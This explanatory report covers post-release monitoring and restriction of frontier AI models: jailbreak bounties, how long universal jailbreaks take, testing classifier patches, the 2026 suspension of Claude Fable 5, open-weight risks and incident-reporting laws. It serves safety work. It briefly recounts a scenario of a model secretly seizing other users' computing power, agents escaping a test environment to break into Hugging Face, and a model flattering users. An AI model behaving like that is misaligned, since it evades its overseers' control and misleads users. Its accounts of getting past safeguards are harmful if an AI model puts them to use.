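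Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks may not always be high enough to compete with the black market. In Clymer and colleagues' model, a novice can have almost $30,000 to spend, and a seller can sell the same method several times. Anthropic pays other firms to watch for such sales and has said it might raise its bounty payments if jailbreaks sell for more elsewhere. It also uses the attacks it receives through the bounty to test whether its monitoring detects them.

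Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can examine several companies' models, but it has no regulatory power and depends on the companies' cooperation. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Without a second test, outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the repair.

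In its 2025 tests of rapid patching, Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into service could take days. It expected to make many repairs in one to ten days, but a basic flaw could take weeks or months to fix. Training the classifier is only a small part of the delay, so a developer that wants to make repairs within three days should practise the other steps, including deciding who approves the change. Clymer and colleagues recommend holding such drills before release.

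Some jailbreak reports need a faster response than others. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it. Ratings can go out of date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that would have been serious in 2021 rates zero today because every ordinary scanner now finds the same software flaw.

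### How much effort safeguards now withstand

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers systems released up to October 2025 and compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the other, which required a new method. AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

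The comparison covers only two models, and companies defend unusually well against biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, put the effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much a company invests in them, so a more capable successor will not necessarily be better protected.

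Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, two governments and several private organisations had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody had reported one by the end of the month, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will.

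These figures do not form a single trend. AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 is how long experts took to succeed, while the thousands of hours for Fable 5 are the total time spent by many people who failed. The 50-hour average in Anthropic's contest was for experimental classifiers larger than those it later deployed, and the company warned that the deployed version might be less robust. Even seven hours of work would cost only about $3,600 at $520 an hour, which is not much protection against someone with money.

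The share of attacks a safeguard blocks can be even more misleading. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who tried 50 times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again, but attackers can also learn from their failures. The time a determined person needs to get past the safeguard is therefore the better measure.

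### The cost of tighter safeguards

A developer has to measure how much legitimate work its safeguards refuse as well as how many attacks they stop, because refusing every request would stop every jailbreak. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the US government's response led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

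Anthropic accepts some of these refusals on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only material within that margin. The margin for biology was extremely wide. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. Two months later, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, the company cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Users could then get help with topics such as symptoms and lab results, but Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

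When Anthropic announced the June repair, it gave the share of attacks blocked but not the rise in refusals. Its announcement of the August update gave the fall in diversions but no figure for protection. Anthropic's 2025 report is more useful because it gives both kinds of figure. After a rapid patch, the success rate of attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the share of legitimate questions blocked on a difficult biology test rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

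Even two such figures don't settle whether a patch has made the classifier better at telling attacks from legitimate requests, because any classifier will stop more attacks if the developer makes it stricter. To find out, the developer can adjust the new version until it refuses as many legitimate requests as the old one, and then compare how many attacks each stops.

An average over all users can also hide a large increase in refusals for one group. Suppose a patch raises Model M's refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.07% of conversations, which adds 2,000 refusals a day across 10 million conversations. If 1,500 of those are in the 10,000 conversations that biologists have each day, the refusal rate for biologists rises by 15 percentage points. The developer should therefore keep a set of real or realistic requests from each affected profession, have specialists confirm that they are legitimate,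 and report each group's refusal rate separately.

Refusing legitimate requests can also weaken security. Anthropic argued in 2025 that few people had a reason to look for jailbreaks because its classifiers blocked only a narrow range of uses. By the same reasoning, a classifier that blocks ordinary biology or programming gives many honest people a reason to look for a way around it, and some will publish what they find.

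### Recognising a patch that stops only the reported example

A developer under pressure may train a classifier on the reported attack, confirm that the attack now fails and stop testing. The 99% figure for Fable 5 concerns the technique that Amazon reported, so it does not show how the classifier performs against related techniques. OpenAI has promised to reproduce, fix and re-test each reported jailbreak, but the promise does not specify how widely it will re-test.

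The test needs attacks that the patch's builders have not seen. For its 2025 figures, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-team exercise and split them in half by date. It had language models write variations on the earlier half, trained the classifier on those variations and tested it on the later half. The fall to 0.53% therefore shows that the patch also worked on attacks that were not used to build it. However, all the prompts came from one exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outside the exercise would.

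Model M's developer can also measure how long it takes to get past the patch. Suppose the reported jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The developer gives ten testers the old method and the patched model, without telling them how the patch works. If they typically get through within an hour by changing the wording, the patch blocks only the specific jailbreak that was reported. If they typically need about 25 hours, the old method saves them little time, so the patch has blocked most of it.

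If several newly reported jailbreaks are variations on one the developer has already patched, the patch was too narrow. The developer should also keep every old attack and rerun them all after each update, because a change that reduces refusals can reopen a weakness that an earlier patch closed.

Some weaknesses will survive several patches. The developer's register allows 48 hours to fix a general method, and a patch that testers can get around in an hour does not count as a fix. If no patch has held by the end of the 48 hours, the developer has to restrict Model M's biology answers.

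## Restricting or withdrawing a model when monitoring finds a danger

If every patch for Model M fails, its developer has to decide which uses to stop, for whom and for how long. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a framework for these decisions, adapted from methods that security teams use after computer break-ins. They expect developers to combine restrictions to suit the danger, so a developer needs to know what each one can do.

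### Five classes of deployment correction

The last column of this table shows how each class applies to the danger that reopened Model M's biology finding: a novice using the model to operate the new design tool.

| Class | Measures | Effect on the novice with the design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list (an allowlist) | Blocking works only once the developer has caught someone; an allowlist keeps strangers out, along with the rest of the public |
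| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Little effect on someone who asks five questions a day, more on an unattended agent |
| Capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can process at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it, limit its autonomy or train an ability away | A filter can block help with the tool and leave other subjects alone |
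| Use cases | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions or disconnect the model from outside tools | Model M can no longer run the design tool, but it can still explain how to |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from sale, cut its power, destroy it or forbid its return until an independent review | Ends all help from Model M, including every harmless use |

Some of these measures can fail to remove the danger. A model trained to avoid dangerous answers may still be able to give them, so a jailbreak can still elicit them. Withdrawing the newest version will not help if the previous one is dangerous for the same reason, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once.

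### Four stages of a response

Long before an incident, the developer decides what would require a restriction, writes a plan that assigns responsibilities, trains staff to follow it, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model is withdrawn.

During monitoring and analysis, staff re-test the released model and collect reports from users, journalists and outside researchers. They separate real incidents from authorised tests and false alarms, and pass serious cases to people who can act on them.

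Execution begins when the team confirms a serious incident. The team warns the government and any companies whose models may have the same problem, and judges the severity. It then limits the immediate damage (containment), for example by closing an account, and addresses the cause (remediation), for example by retraining the model or its classifiers. If a user has already circulated a dangerous design, containment has failed for that design, but a wider restriction can still stop someone else from producing another.

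In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, and decides whether to restore service. It also tells customers what happened, compensates them where appropriate and works out why its earlier risk assessment missed the danger.

In O'Brien and colleagues' story of the raised usage limit, journalists reveal that political operatives are misusing agents that the higher limit made practical. The company's security team calls an emergency meeting and has an existing plan to follow for users who stretch a model's abilities. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. It raises the limit again after spending several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards. The response goes well but starts late, because the company's own monitoring had missed the campaign.

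China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, have almost the same four stages. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, trace the stages to China's law on natural disasters and epidemics. The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, whereas O'Brien and colleagues let each company design its own scale. Zhang and colleagues add that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, so the shared stages do not mean Chinese developers are ready for a biological emergency.

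### Automatic limits and human decisions

A filter has to work automatically, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once the user has it. Other failures can happen too fast for people to stop. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

An automatic limit can respond too late if it relies on an incomplete measurement, as another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios shows, perhaps unintentionally. A model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power, and 15% of its answers become irrelevant. The company automatically suspends most access when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the irrelevant answers, since software uses the rest. Even if users marked every bad answer they saw, the figure would be 1.5%. It reaches 3% only when 30% of the answers are irrelevant, about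 an hour later. The company should have allowed for the unseen answers when setting the limit, or checked some of them itself.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend low thresholds for mild measures and high ones for severe measures. Model M's developer could set software to turn on the biology classifier when the automated test reaches 50%, then have a person check the result the same day. A false alarm would inconvenience biology users for a few hours. Suspending the whole model would harm far more people, so the developer should leave that decision to staff unless the danger could spread within minutes.

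The plan also has to specify which staff can restrict or withdraw the model. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon gives its customer support agents a similar power over defective products. Suppose four people at Model M's developer each have a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency, independently of the others. The chance that they restrict the model is 99% if any one of them can act alone, but 24% if all four have to agree. However, if each of them also raises a false alarm once in five years, letting any one of them act alone would cause almost one unnecessary restriction a year. The developer could therefore let any of the four restrict the model for one day, and require a senior group to decide whether to extend the restriction.

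Senior staff may not be available when the danger appears. In the scenario about stolen computing power, the chief executive and head of security are asleep at 5 a.m., so the night team's leader shuts the model down under the written plan. A company that requires the chief executive's approval should at least name a deputy for every hour of the week.

### Fallbacks and contracts

Restricting a model can cause harm if a hospital or power company depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks with such customers in advance, such as continued access through an allowlist, an older model, ordinary software or human operators. They add that for some decisions, like launching a nuclear weapon, keeping AI out altogether would be safer than relying on a fallback.

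An allowlist can also fail when the developer needs it. In a third scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on a stronger one faster than its developer can repair them. The developer decides against keeping approved customers connected, because the leaked model is good enough at hacking to take over their accounts. It withdraws the stronger model completely and moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators. Customers on an allowlist therefore need a second fallback that does not depend on the restricted model.

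Contracts should state that the developer may restrict the model in an emergency and that customers in critical fields must maintain a backup. They should also exempt emergency restrictions from any promise of continuous service. If Model M's developer promises that the service will work 99.9% of the time each month, it can be interrupted for only about 43 minutes in 30 days. A 19-day suspension would reduce availability to 37%, and without an exemption the developer would have a financial reason to bring back a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues suggest refunds or credits that vary with the type of customer, with the cost settled before release. The developer should also ask its most critical customers to test their backups, because a contract can't ensure that they work.

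### Restricting Model M

The repeated trial put the uplift from Model M at 13 percentage points, above the developer's limit of 10. O'Brien and colleagues give an example of responding to such a danger. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, or a harmless organism whose design requires similar abilities, the developer calls an emergency meeting. It keeps the model available to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

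Withdrawing Model M would interrupt 10 million conversations a day to address a danger in one subject. Developers can now restrict only the requests in that subject. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends only that request to a weaker model, Opus 5. If biology makes up 3% of Model M's traffic, the same arrangement would affect 300,000 conversations a day and leave the other 9.7 million unaffected.

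The developer should first check that the fallback, an older model, is weaker at the dangerous task, because nobody has tested it with the new design tool. The developer can repeat its quick check with 30 novices, giving them the older model and the design tool. If six or more succeed, the developer should refuse the requests instead of diverting them.

A sensible sequence for Model M would be:

1. **Within an hour,** divert or refuse all biology requests, and stop the model from operating biological software.
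2. **Within a day,** restore access for hospitals and other approved customers whose work depends on it, while continuing to monitor their accounts.
3. **Within a few weeks,** replace the broad block with a classifier that covers help with design tools and similar work, and let ordinary health and school questions through.
4. **After outside testing,** offer the restricted abilities to specialists whose identity and institution the developer has checked.

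Before restricting the model, the developer should write down what would end each restriction. It needs evidence that the safeguards now withstand much more than the original 300 hours of attack, or a laboratory trial showing that novices still cannot carry out what they plan. It cannot wait for the uplift in its original trial to fall, because that trial measures the model with its safeguards switched off, so a new classifier would not change the result. O'Brien and colleagues call for an extremely high bar before a developer restores a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. If Model M can't meet that bar, some restrictions may have to be permanent.

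Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions in a similar order. Before it narrowed the original broad block in August, it consulted inside and outside experts and checked that the retrained classifier still caught dangerous and ambiguous requests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. The next version brought an access programme for biology, developed with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company also reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, but part of that drop came from its decision to let users find software flaws, though not develop attacks that exploit them, rather than from a more accurate classifier.

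### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is also the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a major model after release. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Only a small number of partners could use Mythos 5, for defending computer systems. Amazon's report of a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards triggered the suspension. Officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, and Anthropic says nobody told it why.

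The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it cut off all customers that day. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government had ordered a restriction on one group of users, but Anthropic was prepared only for a shutdown. A system for checking users' nationality might have spared American customers the interruption, though it would have required collecting personal information from everyone.

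Anthropic disputed that the technique was dangerous. The report showed Fable 5 finding several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported technique added little to what attackers already had, although it comes from the company that lost the most from the order. The evidence does not rule out that a better technique could have given users access to much more of Mythos 5's abilities.

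The government's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but gave no details. The law firm considers that risk plausible, given the models' reported abilities, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on those grounds has no precedent. The Commerce Department had also previously held that using software remotely does not count as an export.

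On 26 June, the government allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, in effect creating an allowlist. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The order had lasted 18 days, and customers had been without Fable 5 for about 19. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards.

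Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the controls. The public record does not show whether the classifier or these promises mattered more. In 2025, Anthropic expected to make many repairs in one to ten days. A company that plans only for its own repair time may underestimate how long a model will be unavailable if a government must approve its return.

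Some customers found the restored model less useful. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's score on a debugging test by the benchmark group BridgeMind fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and that BridgeMind blamed the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to a weaker model. Nobody has independently verified the figures, but Anthropic had warned that the classifier would flag more harmless programming requests.

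O'Brien and colleagues barely considered a government deciding to restrict a model. In all three of their scenarios, the company makes that decision and then informs the government. In this case the government decided, without consulting other agencies. A senior Commerce official told Congress that the law required no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The Office of Rep. Liccardo's letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the order as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the rest of the industry. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". A government may be more willing than a developer to act against the developer's commercial interests. But it needs enough technical evidence to choose a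 restriction that fits the danger, and the developer usually holds most of that evidence.

### Other restrictions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users too much. One person reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings of answers, and it promised stronger testing. This was a fault in the model's behaviour, not misuse, but if an update causes either kind of danger, the developer can go back to the previous version. That would not work for Model M, which became more dangerous without any update.

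A repair can also introduce new faults. In October 2026, OpenAI changed the model behind the free version of ChatGPT to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. A developer that tests a repair only against the original problem would miss these declines.

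Several other restrictions came before general release, so they were not deployment corrections. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the government's request. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Holding back a new model loses the company sales, but it does not break anything customers have already built.

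Customers can come to depend on a model quickly. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, but Anthropic said it had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. One business customer with employees in Canada sued the government to overturn the order.

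### Why a developer may wait too long

A developer that restricts a model loses money and may lose customers for good. Suppose Model M earns $2 million a day. A suspension of 19 days would cost $38 million in sales, and if a tenth of the customers never came back, the developer would lose another $73 million a year. If the developer blocked only biology uses, and these bring in 3% of revenue, losing all of that revenue for 19 days would cost about $1.1 million. A developer with a narrow restriction ready to use therefore has much less reason to delay than one whose only choice is to shut the model down.

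If competitors continue to sell models with the same dangerous ability, a company that restricts or withdraws its own loses customers and the public gains little safety. The Fable 5 order applied only to Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's tests suggested that rivals' models could do the same work. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competition may push companies to play down risks to release models sooner, which would leave too much dependent on corrections after release.

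They propose remedies for both the financial loss and the competition. Good fallbacks, honest explanations and credits would help a company keep its customers. Companies could share evidence of a danger, so that they all restrict the affected models at about the same time. They could also set up a mutual insurance fund, like those in the shipping industry, to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. Regulators could penalise companies that fail to act.

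Each remedy has a weakness. An insurance fund would reward careless companies unless it charged them more or refused to cover avoidable failures. Penalties work only if a regulator can show that a company knew of the danger, so they may discourage companies from looking for it. Sharing evidence is probably the easiest to arrange, since companies already exchange information about misuse, but a rival has little reason to accept evidence that would cost it sales. A common scale for judging dangers would help, because companies could agree on the response before anyone knew whose model it would affect.

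In late November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledged "costly delays", 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The decision shows that a company under investor pressure can still choose to slow down, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would withdraw a profitable model, because its existing models stayed on sale.

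### When nobody can recall the model

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. Open-weight models also make restrictions on closed models less effective, since people can switch to open-weight ones.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. Neither estimate is for biology. If Model M was among the best models at its release and the design tool appeared a year later, Epoch AI's figure suggests that open-weight models caught up with Model M about eight months before the tool appeared.

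The developer can estimate how much danger a restriction would remove if its trial includes a group with the best open-weight model. Suppose 18% of that group succeed, compared with 24% of those with Model M and 11% of those with only the internet. If everyone barred from Model M switched to the open-weight model, the restriction would remove only 6 of the 13 percentage points of uplift. Some people would not switch, because they would have to find the model and get it running. The restriction is still worthwhile, but the developer should not report that it has removed the danger.

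### The case for open weights

The suspension of Fable 5 strengthened one of the main arguments for open-weight models, which is that nobody can take a downloaded model away from a hospital or law firm overnight. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's control over access a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needs its own AI. Users of open-weight models can also keep their data on their own computers, whereas Anthropic required users to let it keep Fable 5 conversations for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks.

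Researchers also benefit from open-weight models, because they can examine how the models work internally and repeat each other's tests on a version that never changes. Pramod and colleagues, for example, ran some of their misuse monitors on Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Open models also let small companies and people who defend computer systems work without a large developer's permission, which limits how much power a few companies or governments have over the technology.

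O'Brien and colleagues recognise that outsiders have good reasons to want more than superficial access, and recommend looking for other ways to provide it. For instance, a developer could let approved researchers study a closed model in detail. That would serve many research projects, but the researchers would still depend on the developer, which could end their access at any time.

Nearly every open-weight model offers these benefits, but the inability to recall copies matters most for models close to a dangerous level of ability. The best policy is therefore probably to judge each model separately and demand much stronger evidence for the most capable ones.

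### Wider margins before release

A developer that cannot correct a model after release needs a larger safety buffer beforehand. Model M's buffer was worth a factor of 5 in training compute, which lasted about a year and a half if post-training enhancements brought a gain of 3 times a year. That was enough because the developer could re-test the model and respond. If Model M were open-weight and people used it for three years, the buffer would have to cover the whole period:

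3³ = 27

Five times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score on the automated test, so 27 times the compute adds about 20 points. If a score of 60% is dangerous, the developer could release the weights only if the model scored below about 40%. Model M scored 40% at release, so it would be at the limit even before anyone fine-tuned it on biology.

One objection is that three years is too long, because if a better open-weight model appears after a year, the old one no longer adds much danger. A factor of 3 might then be enough. This reasoning is sound for one developer, but if every developer relies on it, each can justify its release by citing the others' models while the ability available to everyone rises past the dangerous level. Developers can avoid this by agreeing on a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary Chinese framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings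 and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, including making harmful biological agents easier to obtain. An open-weight developer would have to treat the yellow line as its last chance to stop, since it could do nothing about copies already released if later enhancements took them past the red line.

### Tracking modified copies

The developer can still search model-sharing sites for versions of its model with refusals removed or extra training in biology, though it will never see versions that people keep private. It can then run its automated test on the most worrying ones it finds. Popularity is a poor guide to which ones to test, because a dangerous version may have few users. If a version scores above the dangerous level, the developer can ask the site to remove it. Removal makes the version harder to find but does not affect copies that people already have.

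Cloud computing companies could help stop large-scale misuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large AI services run on rented computers, so the computers' owners may be able to identify the customer behind a service and shut it down. They suggest, for example, identity checks for new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. This threshold could reveal a large criminal service, but it would miss one person who runs a single copy of a model to plan laboratory work.

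### Warnings and societal adaptation

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model should warn the people who can reduce the harm, such as DNA suppliers, software companies and health authorities. It should warn them privately, because a public account could direct attackers to the ability, and give them enough detail to test their defences. Other model developers need the warning too, since their next open-weight releases may have the same ability.

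Societal adaptation means strengthening society's defences against an ability that many people will soon have. For biology, it includes better DNA screening and faster detection of outbreaks. For hacking, it includes finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. The June exemption for Mythos 5 was partly an example, since it let US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use the model while the public still had no access.

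The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose a closed model is released with a new ability, open-weight models catch up four months later, and DNA suppliers need six months to prepare. If the developer warns the suppliers on the day of release, they will be two months late. If it warns them two months earlier, when its own tests first find the ability, they will be ready just in time.

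Such a schedule assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold in the meantime, that its weights stay private, and that the ability appears in a closed model first. The design tool that made Model M dangerous was free to download from its first day, so defenders had no lag in which to prepare. For such tools, defenders can prepare only before publication, and the DNA suppliers can do so only if the research group warns them while it is still testing the tool.

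## What the law requires and how outsiders can check

Most of the work described so far has been voluntary. For the largest general-purpose models, some of it is now a legal duty under the European Union's AI Act and three similar American state laws. As of December 2026, California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act is about to take effect, and Illinois' SB 315 will follow in stages.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
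|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose, normally above 10²⁵ training operations | General-purpose, above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
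| Regular duty | New report every six months on the most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly review of the safety framework | Yearly review of the safety framework | Yearly review and yearly outside audit |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| New assessment when only the outside world changes | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Only if the developer's own framework promises one | Same as California | Same as California |

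### The European rules

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such risk. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development, release and use, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse.

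The Act does not specify how often a developer must retest a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance another way.

A company that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much like Model M's assumption register. After release, the company must monitor each model's abilities and effects and give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version.

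The developer must reassess the model and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, changes in how people use the model, and incidents involving similar models. They also include developments that make earlier evaluations a poor guide to the real world, so Model M's developer would have to reassess it when the free design tool arrived. If the developer causes the change, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For other changes, it must finish within a "reasonable" time.

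An exception weakens the six-month rule by letting a company skip the regular report if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last one. Model M's developer could argue that this exception applied when the design tool appeared. The developer would then have to update its report only if it knew about the tool and recognised its importance, so the duty to respond to outside changes depends on how well the company watches for them.

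The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

### The American state laws

The state laws have a narrower scope. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. All three apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million in the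 previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. Before it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, leaves the developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer might therefore decide that giving customers a new tool or a higher usage limit isn't a substantial modification and doesn't require a new summary.

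The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The incident rules apply mainly after someone has been hurt. A "critical safety incident" is a catastrophe of this kind, a theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model's deception of its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Jailbreaks and failed attempts at misuse do not count. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents injured nobody,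 so under the shared definition the break-in would be reportable only if it involved that kind of deception.

Developers have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident in Illinois and New York, and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe it, so a slow internal investigation does not extend the deadline. In New York and Illinois, smaller developers of covered models must also report incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

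*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, says that the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can consider further reporting requirements, which could include reports on changes that have not yet hurt anyone.

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register with the state from January 2027 and meet the framework and audit requirements from January 2028. The section on incidents gives no separate starting date, so it should apply from 2027, when the Act takes effect. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to group incident reports with the duties that begin in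 2028, so a cautious developer would prepare to report incidents from 2027.

### What the laws would mean for Model M

Suppose Model M took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its developer has revenue of $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, so it counts as a large developer in all three states. When the design tool appears, the developer has not modified Model M and nobody has been hurt. If the developer has signed the European Code, it must reassess the risk, but the state laws do not specifically require it to do so.

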